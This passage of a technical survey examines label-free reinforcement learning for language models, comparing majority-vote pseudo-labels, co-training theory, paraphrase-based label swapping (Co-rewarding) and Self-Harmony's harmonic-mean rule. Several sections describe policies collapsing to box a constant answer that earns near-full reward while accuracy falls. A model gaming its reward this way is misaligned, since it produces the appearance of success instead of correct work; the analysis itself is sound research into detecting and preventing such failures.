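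The most likely answer can still lose the vote, because each vote uses only a few rollouts. In a simulation by Hwang and colleagues with ten possible answers, two close leaders and eight rollouts per step, the runner-up became dominant in 30 percent of runs. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of rollouts needed for a reliable vote grows with the inverse square of the probability gap between the top two answers, so halving the gap requires about four times as many. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can also win with little support when answers are very scattered, and GRPO then amplifies it. If two rollouts out of eight agree on a wrong answer and the other six are all different, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73.

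Hwang and colleagues also trained three real models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. Once an answer had reached a probability of 95 percent, no other answer overtook it in any of the 1,792 cases they followed. In their simulations, the last change of leader usually came long before that point. This suggests that an outside label is most useful early in training, while the correct answer still appears among the rollouts. They also found that because all the answers in a real network share parameters, one of the two leading answers can lose probability as the less popular ones do. An answer that starts slightly ahead may therefore lose even without bad luck. Their answers were single tokens, so it's unclear how well the predictions apply to long mathematical solutions.

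Scattered answers also change the outcome when two models label each other. Suppose the wrong answers in the earlier pair, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, are all 109 for the first model and all 33 for the second. The second model's label is then usually 33, which the first model never outputs, so the first model's rewards are all 0 and it doesn't change. When the first model's label is the correct answer, 142, the second model's few correct rollouts get a large positive advantage, and when the label is 109, no rollouts match and the second model doesn't change. Both models therefore move towards 142, although according to the theorem both should end up wrong.

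The two-answer model effectively assumes the worst case, in which any wrong label matches every wrong rollout. The harm comes from *shared errors*, where both models give the same wrong answer. A stronger partner that makes the policy's most common mistake can therefore do much more harm than a weaker partner whose mistakes differ from the policy's.

### A constant answer still earns full reward

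*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why majority voting can lead a policy to box the same answer to every question. This collapsed state is stable because a unanimous vote leaves no gradient, and the vote penalizes any rare rollout that deviates.

The paper attributes the spread of one answer across different questions to the parameters that all questions share, such as the bias that the model's last layer adds to each token's score. When an update raises the bias for "0" because 0 won the vote on one question, 0 becomes more likely on every question and then wins more votes. The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it is summed over all the tokens in a rollout, so changing the few tokens in the answer box adds much less to the penalty than changing the whole solution. That would explain why the models reasoned their way to 142 and then boxed 0.

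Ye and colleagues measured such a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which settled on the answer 1. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, out of a maximum of 2 that includes a point for correct formatting. Accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, which is about the share of questions whose correct answer is 1. They tested the explanation by keeping the reward but blocking its gradient on the tokens inside the answer box. Training then stayed stable for ten passes through the data. When they let half of the gradient through, accuracy declined slowly, and at three quarters it collapsed quickly.

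Taking the label from a second view doesn't remove this end state. If the answer to every question is 0 under both views, each view's label for the other is also 0. All rewards are then 1 and all advantages are zero, just as with a single model. A rare rollout with the right answer still gets a penalty, because the other view's label is 0. Likewise, in the theorem of Yang and colleagues, the state in which both models are always wrong is as stable as the one in which both are always right.

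Training can still collapse, but only if both views start giving the same constant answer at around the same time. If A alone starts to drift, five of its eight rollouts might box 0 while three still give 142. Under A's own vote, the zeros get +0.77 and the correct rollouts −1.29, so the drift continues. If B still votes for 142, the signs are reversed and the update pushes A back. A's vote gives B a label of 0, but if B never answers 0, none of its rollouts on that question earn a reward and it doesn't follow A.

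How likely collapse is depends on what the two views have in common. Two wordings of a question go through the same weights, so a habit of giving 0 as the final answer will probably appear on both at once. A slowly updated teacher follows the policy with a delay, which gives its correct labels more time to correct the policy, but the teacher will eventually go wrong too if the policy keeps drifting. Separately trained models aren't linked in either way, although they may have picked up the same default answers in pretraining. But if the labels never change, a constant answer earns a reward only on the questions where the stored label is that answer.

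Zhang and colleagues claim only that their paraphrase method works by "increasing the difficulty of reaching trivial solutions". When Ye and colleagues trained a model with that method for ten passes through the data, it eventually degenerated, but its predictions became more and more uncertain rather than settling on a constant answer. In the same experiment, plain majority voting ended in near-unanimous answers, almost none of them correct.

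## What co-training theory requires of the two views

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, introduced the idea that two learners can label examples for each other. They used it to sort web pages, where a person can label only a few pages but a crawler can collect millions. They and later researchers proved theorems about when this works. No language-model scheme satisfies all their premises, but the theorems show when agreement between two views is evidence that an answer is right.

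### Independent views and a weak starting rule

Blum and Mitchell's task was to find the course home pages among 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. The two views of each page were its own text and the text of the links that point to it. They trained one classifier on each view, starting from 12 labelled pages. In every round, each classifier labelled the four pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set.

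After 30 rounds, the page-text classifier's test error was 6.2 percent, compared with 12.9 percent when it trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The link-text classifier improved much less, from 12.4 to 11.6 percent. The two classifiers combined had an error of 5.0 percent, down from 11.1 percent.

Their theorem covers a simpler version, in which a rule on one view labels the examples once and a learner on the other view trains on those labels. It has four premises:

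- **Sufficiency.** Some rule that uses only the page text gives every page its correct label, and so does some rule that uses only the link text.
- **Conditional independence.** Among course pages, the link text carries no further information about the page text. The same is true among the other pages.
- **A weakly useful starting rule.** The rule marks a non-negligible share of pages as positive, and those pages are noticeably more likely than average to be course pages.
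- **Noise tolerance.** The learner on the other view can learn from labels that contain random errors.

If all four conditions hold, the learner can reach any desired accuracy with high probability, using no labelled examples beyond any used to create the starting rule.

The starting rule can be very poor. Suppose half of all pages are course pages, and a rule marks 10 percent of pages as positive, of which 70 percent are course pages. This rule misses 86 percent of the course pages and wrongly marks 6 percent of the others, so the two error rates add up to 0.92. Blum and Mitchell prove that a noise-tolerant learner succeeds whenever this sum is below 1. *Rate or Fate?* gives the same threshold for GRPO.

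Conditional independence makes the rule's mistakes random with respect to the other view. If the rule instead mislabelled every page about a research group, a learner that reads the page text could recognise those pages and learn the same mistake.

Language-model schemes come close to meeting the sufficiency requirement, because a mathematics problem and a faithful paraphrase of it each determine the answer. A small model may still be unable to work that answer out. The pretrained model can serve as the starting rule, at least on questions where it does better than guessing.

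Independence is much harder to satisfy. One person usually writes a web page and other people write the links to it, but even there Blum and Mitchell concede that the assumption is "not really so plausible after all". A paraphrase is derived from the original question, and two peer models usually read exactly the same question. Blum and Mitchell give identical views as their example of data from which co-training may learn nothing.

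Yang and colleagues also assume independence in their theorem about two models that label each other, but only between the two groups of rollouts on a given question, conditional on the current policies. This holds whenever the models sample separately, even if they are identical copies whose votes tend to fail on the same questions. Co-training needs the stronger condition of independence across questions, so that a mistake by one view doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

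### Why agreement can't identify the correct labels

Blum and Mitchell represent the data as a graph. Every page text is a point on the left, every link text is a point on the right, and a line joins a page text to a link text if the two can occur together. The two views of a page must get the same label, so all points connected directly or through other points must share one label.

Under conditional independence, any course-page text can occur with any course-page link text, and the same holds for other pages, so each class forms one connected group. Unlabelled data is enough to find the two groups but not to tell which one contains the course pages. Four labellings make the views agree on every page: the correct one, its exact reverse, "course page" for everything and "other" for everything. Co-training needs the starting rule to choose among them.

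The same ambiguity appears in the error rates. Suppose two views answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one is wrong, which has probability $2e(1-e)$. If they disagree on 32 percent of questions, $e$ could be either 20 percent or 80 percent.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turn disagreement into a bound on error. They keep the independence assumption but allow any number of labels, and their rules can abstain. Take the examples to which the second rule gives a particular label and on which the first rule doesn't abstain, and let $d$ be the share on which the first rule gives a different label. With enough examples, the first rule's error for that label is at most about

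$$\frac{d}{1-2d}.$$

Disagreement of 10 percent guarantees an error of at most 12.5 percent. At 32 percent disagreement, the bound is a useless 89 percent, even though the true error could be 20 percent.

The guarantee also holds only up to a permutation of the labels, so the rules may find the right categories but give them the wrong names. Correcting the names takes a few labelled examples. The theorem excludes rules that always give the same answer, because it requires the rules to agree more often than they disagree on every label, with enough examples of each.

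An agreement reward has no such requirement, so it doesn't rule out boxing 0 as the answer to every math question, which is the counterpart of calling every page "other". A permutation also has a counterpart: if two models both report the numerator whenever a question asks for $m+n$, they agree perfectly and are wrong almost every time.

The problem is worse for open-ended questions because the graph is poorly connected. Two wordings of a question connect to each other but usually not to any other question, so changing the answer to one question in both views leaves agreement intact. With 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{100}$ consistent sets of answers, only one of which is correct. Only the model's tendency to treat similar questions alike links them.

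The formal bound also gives no guarantee for models of this size. Its sampling-error term grows with the ratio of the number of bits needed to write down the two rules to the number of examples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters takes billions of bits to write down, while DAPO has only about 17,400 questions.

### Two views that are each right 80 percent of the time

How reliable an agreed answer is depends on how often both views are wrong together. For example, two views might each be right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions. Each question has only one wrong answer, so the views agree whenever both are wrong.

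| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94.1% |
| Often shared | 75% | 10% | 15% | 83.3% |
| Identical | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% |

With independent errors, both views are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of questions and both are right on 64 percent, so 64 of every 68 agreed answers are right. In the middle row, each view is wrong while the other is right on only 5 percent of questions, and 75 of every 90 agreed answers are right. With identical errors, agreed answers are no more accurate than those of a single view. The agreement rate rises from 68 to 90 to 100 percent across the three cases, so high agreement can be a sign that the views share errors.

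Now suppose one view is the policy, which gives a single answer per question, and the other supplies the labels. A fifth of the labels are wrong in every row. On a yes-or-no question a wrong label always gives a wrong reward, so reward accuracy is always 80 percent, but the kind of mistake depends on how the two views' errors are related. When the errors are independent, 16 of every 20 wrong rewards deny credit to a right answer and only 4 reward a wrong one. When the errors are identical, all 20 reward a wrong answer.

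This difference matters for Blum and Mitchell's threshold. With independent errors, a wrong answer earns the reward 20 percent of the time and a right answer fails to earn it 20 percent of the time, which adds up to 0.4. In the middle row, the rates are 75 and 6.25 percent, which add up to about 0.81. With identical errors, every answer earns the reward whether or not it is right, so the sum is exactly 1 and the reward carries no information about correctness.

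Even two models with nothing in common are unlikely to have independent errors, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models are always right on the easy half of the questions, and each is right 60 percent of the time on the hard half, with independent errors there. Each is right 80 percent of the time overall, but both are wrong on 8 percent of all questions, instead of the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent across all questions. Differences in difficulty alone therefore lower the share of agreed answers that are right from 94.1 to 89.5 percent.

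Most of the mathematics questions used in these experiments have many possible wrong answers, which can help a lot. Take the middle row again, where both views are wrong on 15 percent of questions, and vary how often their wrong answers match:

| How often two wrong answers match | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| One time in ten | 98.0% |
| Half the time | 90.9% |
| Always | 83.3% |

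If wrong answers always match, an open-ended question is no better than a yes-or-no question. How often they match probably depends on the type of mistake. Slips in arithmetic can produce many different numbers, but stopping at the numerator of 109/33 always gives 109. The advantage of open-ended questions therefore depends on the rate of shared errors. Yang and colleagues found that errors overlapped less between models from different families than between models from the same family.

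### Expansion instead of independence

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, show that co-training can work without independence. Their condition concerns where the two classifiers are confident. Looking only at the positive examples, they call the data *ε-expanding* if, for any set of examples that each classifier might be confident about,

$$\Pr(\text{exactly one is confident}) \ \ge\ \varepsilon \cdot \min\big[\Pr(\text{both are}),\ \Pr(\text{neither is})\big].$$

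For example, suppose both classifiers are confident on 20 percent of the positive examples, exactly one is confident on 5 percent, and neither is confident on the remaining 75 percent. Then ε can be at most 0.25. On the 5 percent, the confident classifier can label examples for the other. If both are confident on exactly the same examples, neither can give the other new labels, and co-training stops.

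The theorem also assumes that each view is sufficient, and that the learning algorithms can learn from positive examples alone without ever being confident and wrong. If the classifiers start out confident on a share $\rho$ of the positive examples, co-training reaches a target error $\tau$ with high probability in a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log\frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{\rho}\right).$$

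Expansion can hold even when the two views are very similar. In one case from Balcan and colleagues, each view has $d$ coordinates, and the second view is a copy of the first with one random coordinate redrawn. These views are far from independent, but the distribution still expands at a rate of order $1/d$. Such near-copies need many rounds of exchanging labels, while one round can be enough for independent views because even a small confident set spreads to almost all of the positive examples.

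Language models clearly break this result's premise about confidence, because all of a model's rollouts can agree on a wrong answer. The vote then makes that answer the label, with nothing to mark it as doubtful. The result otherwise looks promising for paraphrase schemes, since a paraphrase is also a near-copy of the question.

Balcan and colleagues also consider what happens when the premise fails, though only with a heuristic argument and simulations. They suppose that the two views conflict on a small share of examples, so that confidence spreads from positive examples to negative ones. The share of positives covered correctly and the share of negatives covered wrongly then both grow, each quickly at first and more slowly as fewer examples remain uncovered.

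At the start, the correct region is far ahead of the wrong one and accuracy rises. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy peaks when the share of positives covered and the share of negatives covered add up to 1. For example, when 90 percent of the positives and 10 percent of the negatives are covered, both shares are growing at about the same speed. After that, the correct region has little room left to grow while the wrong one keeps growing, so accuracy falls. Simulations with conflict rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent showed the same general pattern.

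The majority-vote runs of Shafayat and colleagues rose and fell in a similar way, but they ended in a template answer. The simulation shows that two separate views can produce such a curve without any constant answer, because mistakes keep spreading after most correct labels have been learned.

### Two learners that read the same input

Language-model work treats a peer model as a second view, but in the original co-training sense, two models that read the same question share a single view. Wang and Zhou, in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, show that co-training can still work in this case if the two learners differ enough.

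Their theorem starts with two classifiers whose errors are below 50 percent, both trained on $l$ correctly labelled examples. One of them, the teacher, has an error of at most $a$ and labels $u$ further examples. The other, the student, has an error of at most $b$ and retrains on all $l+u$ examples. If the retrained student differs from the teacher on a share $D$ of examples, the new bound on its error is

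$$b + \frac{u}{l}\,(a-D),$$

or zero if this is negative. The bound therefore improves when the student differs from the teacher more often than the teacher is wrong.

The bound is hard to use as a guarantee because its proof has very restrictive conditions. According to the proof's formulas, if the teacher's labels contain up to 160 mistakes, the bound holds with 90 percent confidence only when the student chooses among no more than three candidate classifiers, while training a neural network means choosing among vastly more.

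Wang and Zhou's other theorem is more relevant to training without an answer key. If the teacher's labels greatly outnumber the ground-truth labels, the student becomes a near-copy of the teacher, with nearly the same error, and the two stop improving each other. A label-free run has no ground-truth labels, so $l=0$, the bound above is undefined, and the teacher supplies every label from the first step. The policy's pretrained abilities partly replace the labelled examples, but training can overwrite those abilities, whereas Wang and Zhou's learners keep their $l$ correct examples in every round.

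They also ran experiments in which a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier, both using the same input, labelled examples for each other over 50 rounds. On a mushroom data set with six labelled examples, the classifiers' error rates fell from about 17 to about 13 percent, and their disagreement fell from 6.0 to 2.7 percent. On a tic-tac-toe data set with 20 labelled examples, disagreement fell from 19.7 to 8.4 percent, but both error rates fell only from about 43 to 42 percent.

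### Labels that change as the models train

In Blum and Mitchell's theorem, independence is a property of the web pages. One classifier reads only the page text and the other only the link text. However training changes them, a mistake by one on a new course page gives no information about whether the other is also wrong. Both can still become inaccurate, but they can't both learn to miss the same type of course page.

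Two language models that read the same question have no such protection. Any independence between their errors depends on their current weights, and training changes those weights to make the models agree. When the peer's wrong label matches an answer that the policy sometimes gives, the policy learns to give that answer more often. A pair of models can therefore start in the first row of the 80 percent table and drift towards the last. Their agreement rate would rise, just as it would if both models were improving.

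Blum and Mitchell's classifiers label only the pages they are most confident about, and those labels stay fixed. But an agreement reward usually needs a label for every question in the batch, even when the votes are almost evenly split, and each update changes the answers that produce the next labels. The run in which Shafayat and colleagues stored all their labels before training is closer to the setting of the 1998 theorem, although it had no second view.

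Random mistakes do less harm in co-training because a classifier fits one rule to many examples, so the mistakes tend to cancel out. In GRPO, all the rollouts on a question share one label, so sampling more of them doesn't help if that label is wrong. Mistakes can cancel only across questions, through the model's shared parameters, but a constant answer also spreads through those parameters.

A classifier can also learn from its peer a label it would never have predicted, but a policy gets no reward for an answer it never samples. It therefore picks up from its peer only mistakes it was already inclined to make, and the two models are most likely to share those mistakes.

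For these reasons, a low overlap in errors before training is only weak evidence that the overlap will stay low later in the run. Measuring it again during training requires a small set of questions with known answers. The same set can show whether the models have settled on a consistent but wrong way of answering, which agreement can't reveal.

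## Rewarding agreement across paraphrased questions

Rewording the question is a cheap way to get a second view, because training still involves only one model. It relies on the correct answer staying the same under any wording, while at least some mistakes depend on how the question is phrased. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a training method that they call Co-rewarding-I. (Their Co-rewarding-II takes labels from a slowly updated copy of the policy, and Co-rewarding-III combines both ideas.)

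### One training step with two wordings

Before training starts, another language model rewrites every question once, "using different wording and a different real-world scenario". The instruction also tells it to keep the mathematical logic and the final answer unchanged, and not to copy phrases or sentence structures. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for the original question and eight for the rewritten one.
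2. A majority vote within each group gives two pseudo-labels.
3. The groups swap labels. A rollout on the original question earns 1 if its answer matches the vote from the rewritten question, and vice versa.
4. GRPO computes the advantages separately within each group of eight.
5. The optimiser adds the two objectives and updates one set of weights.

In one of their examples, Sam takes a job for 20 days. He earns $60 for each day he works and loses $30 for each day he doesn't, and he ends up with $660. The question is how many days he didn't work. If that number is $d$, then $60(20-d)-30d=660$, so $d=6$. In the rewritten version, a contractor earns $60 for each day the work is on time and pays a $30 fine for each day of delay. The question is how many days the job was delayed, and the answer is still 6.

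An easy mistake is to answer 14, the number of days Sam *did* work. Suppose (with invented counts) that the policy makes this mistake in five of eight rollouts on the original wording, but in only two of eight on the rewritten one:

| Wording | Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with swapped labels | Advantage with its own vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 (correct) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| Original | 14 | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
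| Rewritten | 6 (correct) | 6 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| Rewritten | 14 | 2 | +1.73 | −1.73 |

Under the swap, the formula from the two-answer analysis gives the correct answer's log-odds a push of +0.48 on the original wording and −0.43 on the rewritten one. If both pushes affect the shared weights equally, the net effect is slightly positive, whereas it would be slightly negative if each side used its own vote. The theorem of Yang and colleagues also favours the correct answer here, since 3/8 and 6/8 add up to more than 1, but it assumes two models with separate weights.

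When the two votes agree, each wording keeps the same label after the swap. Co-rewarding-I therefore differs from ordinary majority voting on both wordings only where the votes disagree. Such questions become rarer as training makes the policy's answers more consistent across wordings, so the method gradually becomes the same as majority voting, which it was meant to improve on.

### The rewriter and its success rate

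Zhang and colleagues rewrote the questions with Qwen3-32B, which has at least four times as many parameters as any policy they trained. They also tried two smaller rewriters on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each set of pairs.

| Rewriter | Questions rewritten | Success rate | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7,498 | 99.97% | 81.2 | 93.70 |
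| Qwen3-8B | 7,477 | 99.69% | 79.2 | 92.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,060 | 27.47% | 78.2 | 87.41 |

The success rate is the number of rewritten questions divided by the number of originals. Zhang and colleagues describe no check that a rewrite keeps the original question's meaning and answer, so a fluent rewrite with a different answer would count as a success. The instruction requires the output to appear between fixed markers, so some of the smallest model's failures may be formatting errors.

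Majority voting on the original questions alone scored 79.8 on MATH500 and 89.76 on GSM8K. The paraphrase method scored slightly lower on MATH500 with the 8B rewriter, and lower on both benchmarks with the 1.7B rewriter. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop with the 1.7B rewriter largely to the loss of training questions. That can't explain the two-point drop on MATH500 with the 8B rewriter, which produced only 21 fewer rewrites than the 32B. Its rewrites may be less faithful or less varied, or the difference may be noise, since two points on MATH500 is ten questions.

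Anyone setting up such a run could measure faithfulness directly on a sample. If a person reads 100 random pairs and finds none in which the paraphrase changed the answer, the true rate of changed answers is below 3 percent with about 95 percent confidence. On MATH, that would still allow up to about 225 pairs with changed answers.

### Results on MATH, and what the swap contributes

The table compares three ways of training on the MATH questions. The "paraphrase" columns are Co-rewarding-I with the 32B rewriter.

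| Policy | MATH500, vote | MATH500, paraphrase | MATH500, answer key | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, paraphrase | GSM8K, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.6 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 84.5 | 89.6 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 65.2 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 81.6 | 83.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.8 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 77.9 |

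The method also beat majority voting by 1.4 points on MATH500 for both Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. It scored 2.6 points lower than majority voting on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The accuracy gains are therefore mostly small.

These scores understate how much more stable Co-rewarding-I was than majority voting. On MATH, Co-rewarding-I stayed stable for every model, but majority voting collapsed for both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so its scores of 74.4 and 65.2 must come from checkpoints before the collapse. Zhang and colleagues also tracked the accuracy of the votes. Under majority voting, it peaked early and then fell sharply, especially on the harder questions, while under Co-rewarding-I it held steady for both wordings.

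Some of the gain could come simply from having twice as many questions. To test this, they trained with majority voting on the union of the original and rewritten questions, with each wording labelled by its own vote. This isolates the effect of the swap:

| Policy and benchmark | Vote, originals only | Vote, union | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
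| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K | 89.76 | 93.48 | 93.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH500 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 78.77 | 80.52 | 79.45 |

On GSM8K, the extra questions account for nearly all the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base, and for Llama the swap does worse than the union. A likely reason is that the rewriter is instructed to use real-world scenarios, so it may produce training data that looks more like GSM8K's word problems.

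On MATH500, the swap scores 1.0 and 2.2 points higher than the union. With 500 questions, the sampling error of a single score near 80 is about 1.8 points, so the Qwen difference in particular is weak evidence. The runs that didn't collapse are stronger evidence for swapping.

### Collapse on DAPO-14k

Co-rewarding-I did collapse when used for training on DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO, which has about 14,100 questions. Qwen3-8B-Base then scored 78.4 on MATH500 and Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.8, almost the same as with majority voting (78.6 and 73.4) and far below training with the answer key (86.6 and 83.6).

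Zhang and colleagues suggest that the MATH questions allow more varied rewrites. They had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, score the original and rewritten questions for how rich the background was and how complex the vocabulary and sentences were:

| Change from original to rewrite | MATH | DAPO-14k |
|---|---|---|
| Background richness | +4.91% | +4.65% |
| Vocabulary complexity | +4.79% | +1.95% |
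| Sentence complexity | +9.05% | +4.19% |

The rewrites changed the MATH questions more, but these scores measure how elaborate the text is. The method depends on the policy making different mistakes on the two wordings, which the scores don't show. The share of questions on which the two votes disagree would be a more direct measure, especially on a sample with known answers.

The data sets also differ in difficulty. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base already solves most of MATH500, but its votes are right on only about 25 percent of DAPO-14k questions. When most votes are wrong, a swap often replaces one wrong label with another. The DAPO-14k runs were also longer, 300 to 330 steps against 170 to 220 on MATH, so some of the MATH runs might have failed if they had continued, as the method did in the ten-pass run by Ye and colleagues. Two data sets are too few to show how much each of these differences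 matters.

Training on a third set, OpenRS (7,000 questions), gave mixed results. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 72.8 on MATH500 with paraphrases and 76.0 with majority voting, but on GSM8K it scored 83.9 with paraphrases and 64.1 with majority voting. These results fit the idea that paraphrasing mainly helps with word problems.

### Self-Harmony's test for support under both wordings

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Harmony*, let the policy write its own paraphrases, so they need no separate rewriter. They also replace the swap with a single label for both wordings. If $p_0(a)$ is the share of rollouts on the original question that give answer $a$, and $p_1(a)$ is the share on the paraphrase, the label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean:

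$$h(a)=\frac{2\,p_0(a)\,p_1(a)}{p_0(a)+p_1(a)}$$

Take Sam's problem again, with a second common mistake. If the policy assumes that the contractor still earns $60 on a delayed day, the equation becomes $1200-30d=660$ and the answer is 18. Suppose the original wording mostly leads to 14 and the rewritten one mostly to 18:

| Answer | Rollouts, original | Rollouts, rewritten | Total votes | Harmonic mean |
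|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 14 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.208 |
| 18 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0.208 |

For 14, the harmonic mean is $2 \times 0.625 \times 0.125 / 0.75 = 0.208$. The correct answer has the highest harmonic mean and becomes the label, even though it has the fewest votes in total. The two correct rollouts on each side then get an advantage of +1.73, before Self-Harmony's adjustments to the paraphrase reward. If each side used its own vote, both labels would be wrong. Swapping the labels would also leave both wrong, and would give an advantage of +2.65 to the single 18 on the original side and the single 14 on the rewritten side.

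Another way to write the formula shows why this happens. With $m$ as the average of the two shares and $d$ as their difference,

$$h = m - \frac{d^2}{4m}.$$

An answer's score is its average share of the votes across the two wordings, minus a penalty for how much that share depends on the wording. The answer 14 has an average share of 0.375 and a penalty of 0.167, so it scores 0.208, while 6 has an average share of 0.25 and no penalty, so it scores 0.25. An answer that never appears under one wording scores zero, however popular it is under the other.

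Wang and colleagues derive the rule from an objective that favours answers with a lot of support but penalises answers that reveal which wording the policy saw. The harmonic mean maximises a second-order approximation of this objective when the penalty weight is 2. The derivation assumes that the correct answer has about the same probability under both wordings and that the probabilities of wrong answers vary.

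The same table shows what happens if that assumption fails. Suppose the answer in the second row is correct, and the policy understands the original question well but is confused by the paraphrase. The label then goes to the wrong answer, the one with two rollouts on each side, even though the vote on the original question alone was right. Wang and colleagues found that several models keep correct answers under a paraphrase significantly more often than wrong ones. That supports the assumption on average, but is weak evidence about the hard questions, where the label matters most.

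If no answer appears under both wordings, all answers tie with a score of zero. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* restates the rule with a convention for answers that never appear at all, but this doesn't break such ties.

 The same 2026 paper notes that Self-Harmony also trains the paraphrasing itself, with rewards for format and diversity.

In practice, the policy writes a paraphrase and solves it within a single response. This saves a model call, but the original question remains in the context while the policy solves the paraphrase. In Co-rewarding-I, the policy solves the rewritten question without the original in its context, so the two views are better separated in this respect.

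A response that paraphrases the question and solves it earns a reward only if its answer matches the label. Two penalties reduce that reward, one for bad formatting and one based on how far the answers to the two wordings diverge. Wang and colleagues say the divergence penalty favours meaningfully different paraphrases. But in their formula, more divergence means less reward, which would favour paraphrases that leave the policy's answers unchanged.

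### Testing both methods with equal resources

Wang and colleagues compared their method with majority voting and with the swapped labels of Zhang and colleagues, giving every method the same total number of rollouts. For the swapped labels, they replaced the 32B rewriter with a model the same size as the policy. As in TTRL, they trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same benchmark.

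| Policy | MATH500, vote | MATH500, swap | MATH500, Self-Harmony | GPQA, vote | GPQA, swap | GPQA, Self-Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 64.6 | 64.7 | 69.6 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 75.8 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 36.5 | 24.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 79.0 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 39.3 | 24.4 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.4 | 55.2 | 55.4 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 46.7 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 28.9 |

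Without a strong rewriter, the swap has almost no advantage over majority voting on MATH500 for the Qwen models. On GPQA-Diamond, it does much worse than majority voting for the two larger models, and Qwen3-8B-Base falls below the 33.4 it scored before training. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Rewrites may change the order of GPQA's multiple-choice options, so that the right letter for one wording is the wrong label for the other.

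Training with swapped labels wasn't more stable than majority voting here either. Across 30 combinations of model and benchmark, Wang and colleagues marked five runs with swapped labels as degrading significantly after their peak, compared with three for majority voting and none for Self-Harmony. They reported the peak score for the marked runs.

Self-Harmony ranks first in 28 of the 30 combinations, including three ties. Some margins are tiny, such as 59.04 against 59.03 on AMC for Qwen3-8B-Base. The advantage is clearest for the smallest Qwen model and for Llama.

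They also kept the rest of Self-Harmony fixed and changed only how it chooses labels, which gave these MATH500 scores:

| Label rule | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Each wording's own vote | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| Swapped votes | 76.5 | 78.4 |

Swapping labels is the worst of the three here, but in the ablation by Zhang and colleagues it beat each wording's own vote by 1.0 and 2.2 points. The setups differ in the rewriter, the training questions and the form of the reward. Together, the two ablations provide little evidence that swapping labels raises accuracy by itself. The harmonic mean looks somewhat better, but it beats each wording's own vote by only about one point, and no other group has repeated the comparison.

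### Mistakes that rewording doesn't fix

A rewrite can change the answer. If the contractor version asked how many days the work was *on time*, its correct answer would be 14. Suppose seven of eight rollouts on the original question correctly give 6 and one gives 14. If the majority on the faulty rewrite correctly answers 14, swapping makes 14 the label for the original, so the one wrong rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38. Majority voting on a training set with both wordings would avoid this, because each question would keep its own vote. Swapping therefore makes faithful rewriting much more important, and it can do harm on questions the policy already solves.

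The harmonic mean is less exposed to this. If every rollout on the original question gives 6 and every rollout on the faulty rewrite gives 14, both answers score zero. But if one in eight rollouts on each version gives the other version's answer, 6 and 14 tie at 0.219 and the choice of label is arbitrary.

Many mistakes also recur when a question is faithfully rewritten. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, Karen drives 165 miles between 9:40 a.m. and 1:20 p.m., and the question asks for her average speed. The trip takes 3 hours and 40 minutes, so the answer is 45 miles per hour. A policy that treats this as 3.4 hours gets about 48.5. The rewritten version replaces Karen with an unnamed traveller but keeps the times and the distance, so the same mistake can make both votes come out at 48.5. Neither swapping nor the harmonic mean will help. A rewrite that changed the numbers might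 expose the error, but its answer could not be used directly as a label for the original question.

Even with perfect paraphrases, the current policy produces both labels, so a habit such as giving 0 as the final answer can spread to both wordings at once. Self-Harmony scores an answer by the harmonic mean of its frequencies under the two wordings, so a constant answer that appears under only one scores zero. Once that answer dominates under both wordings, the method selects it.

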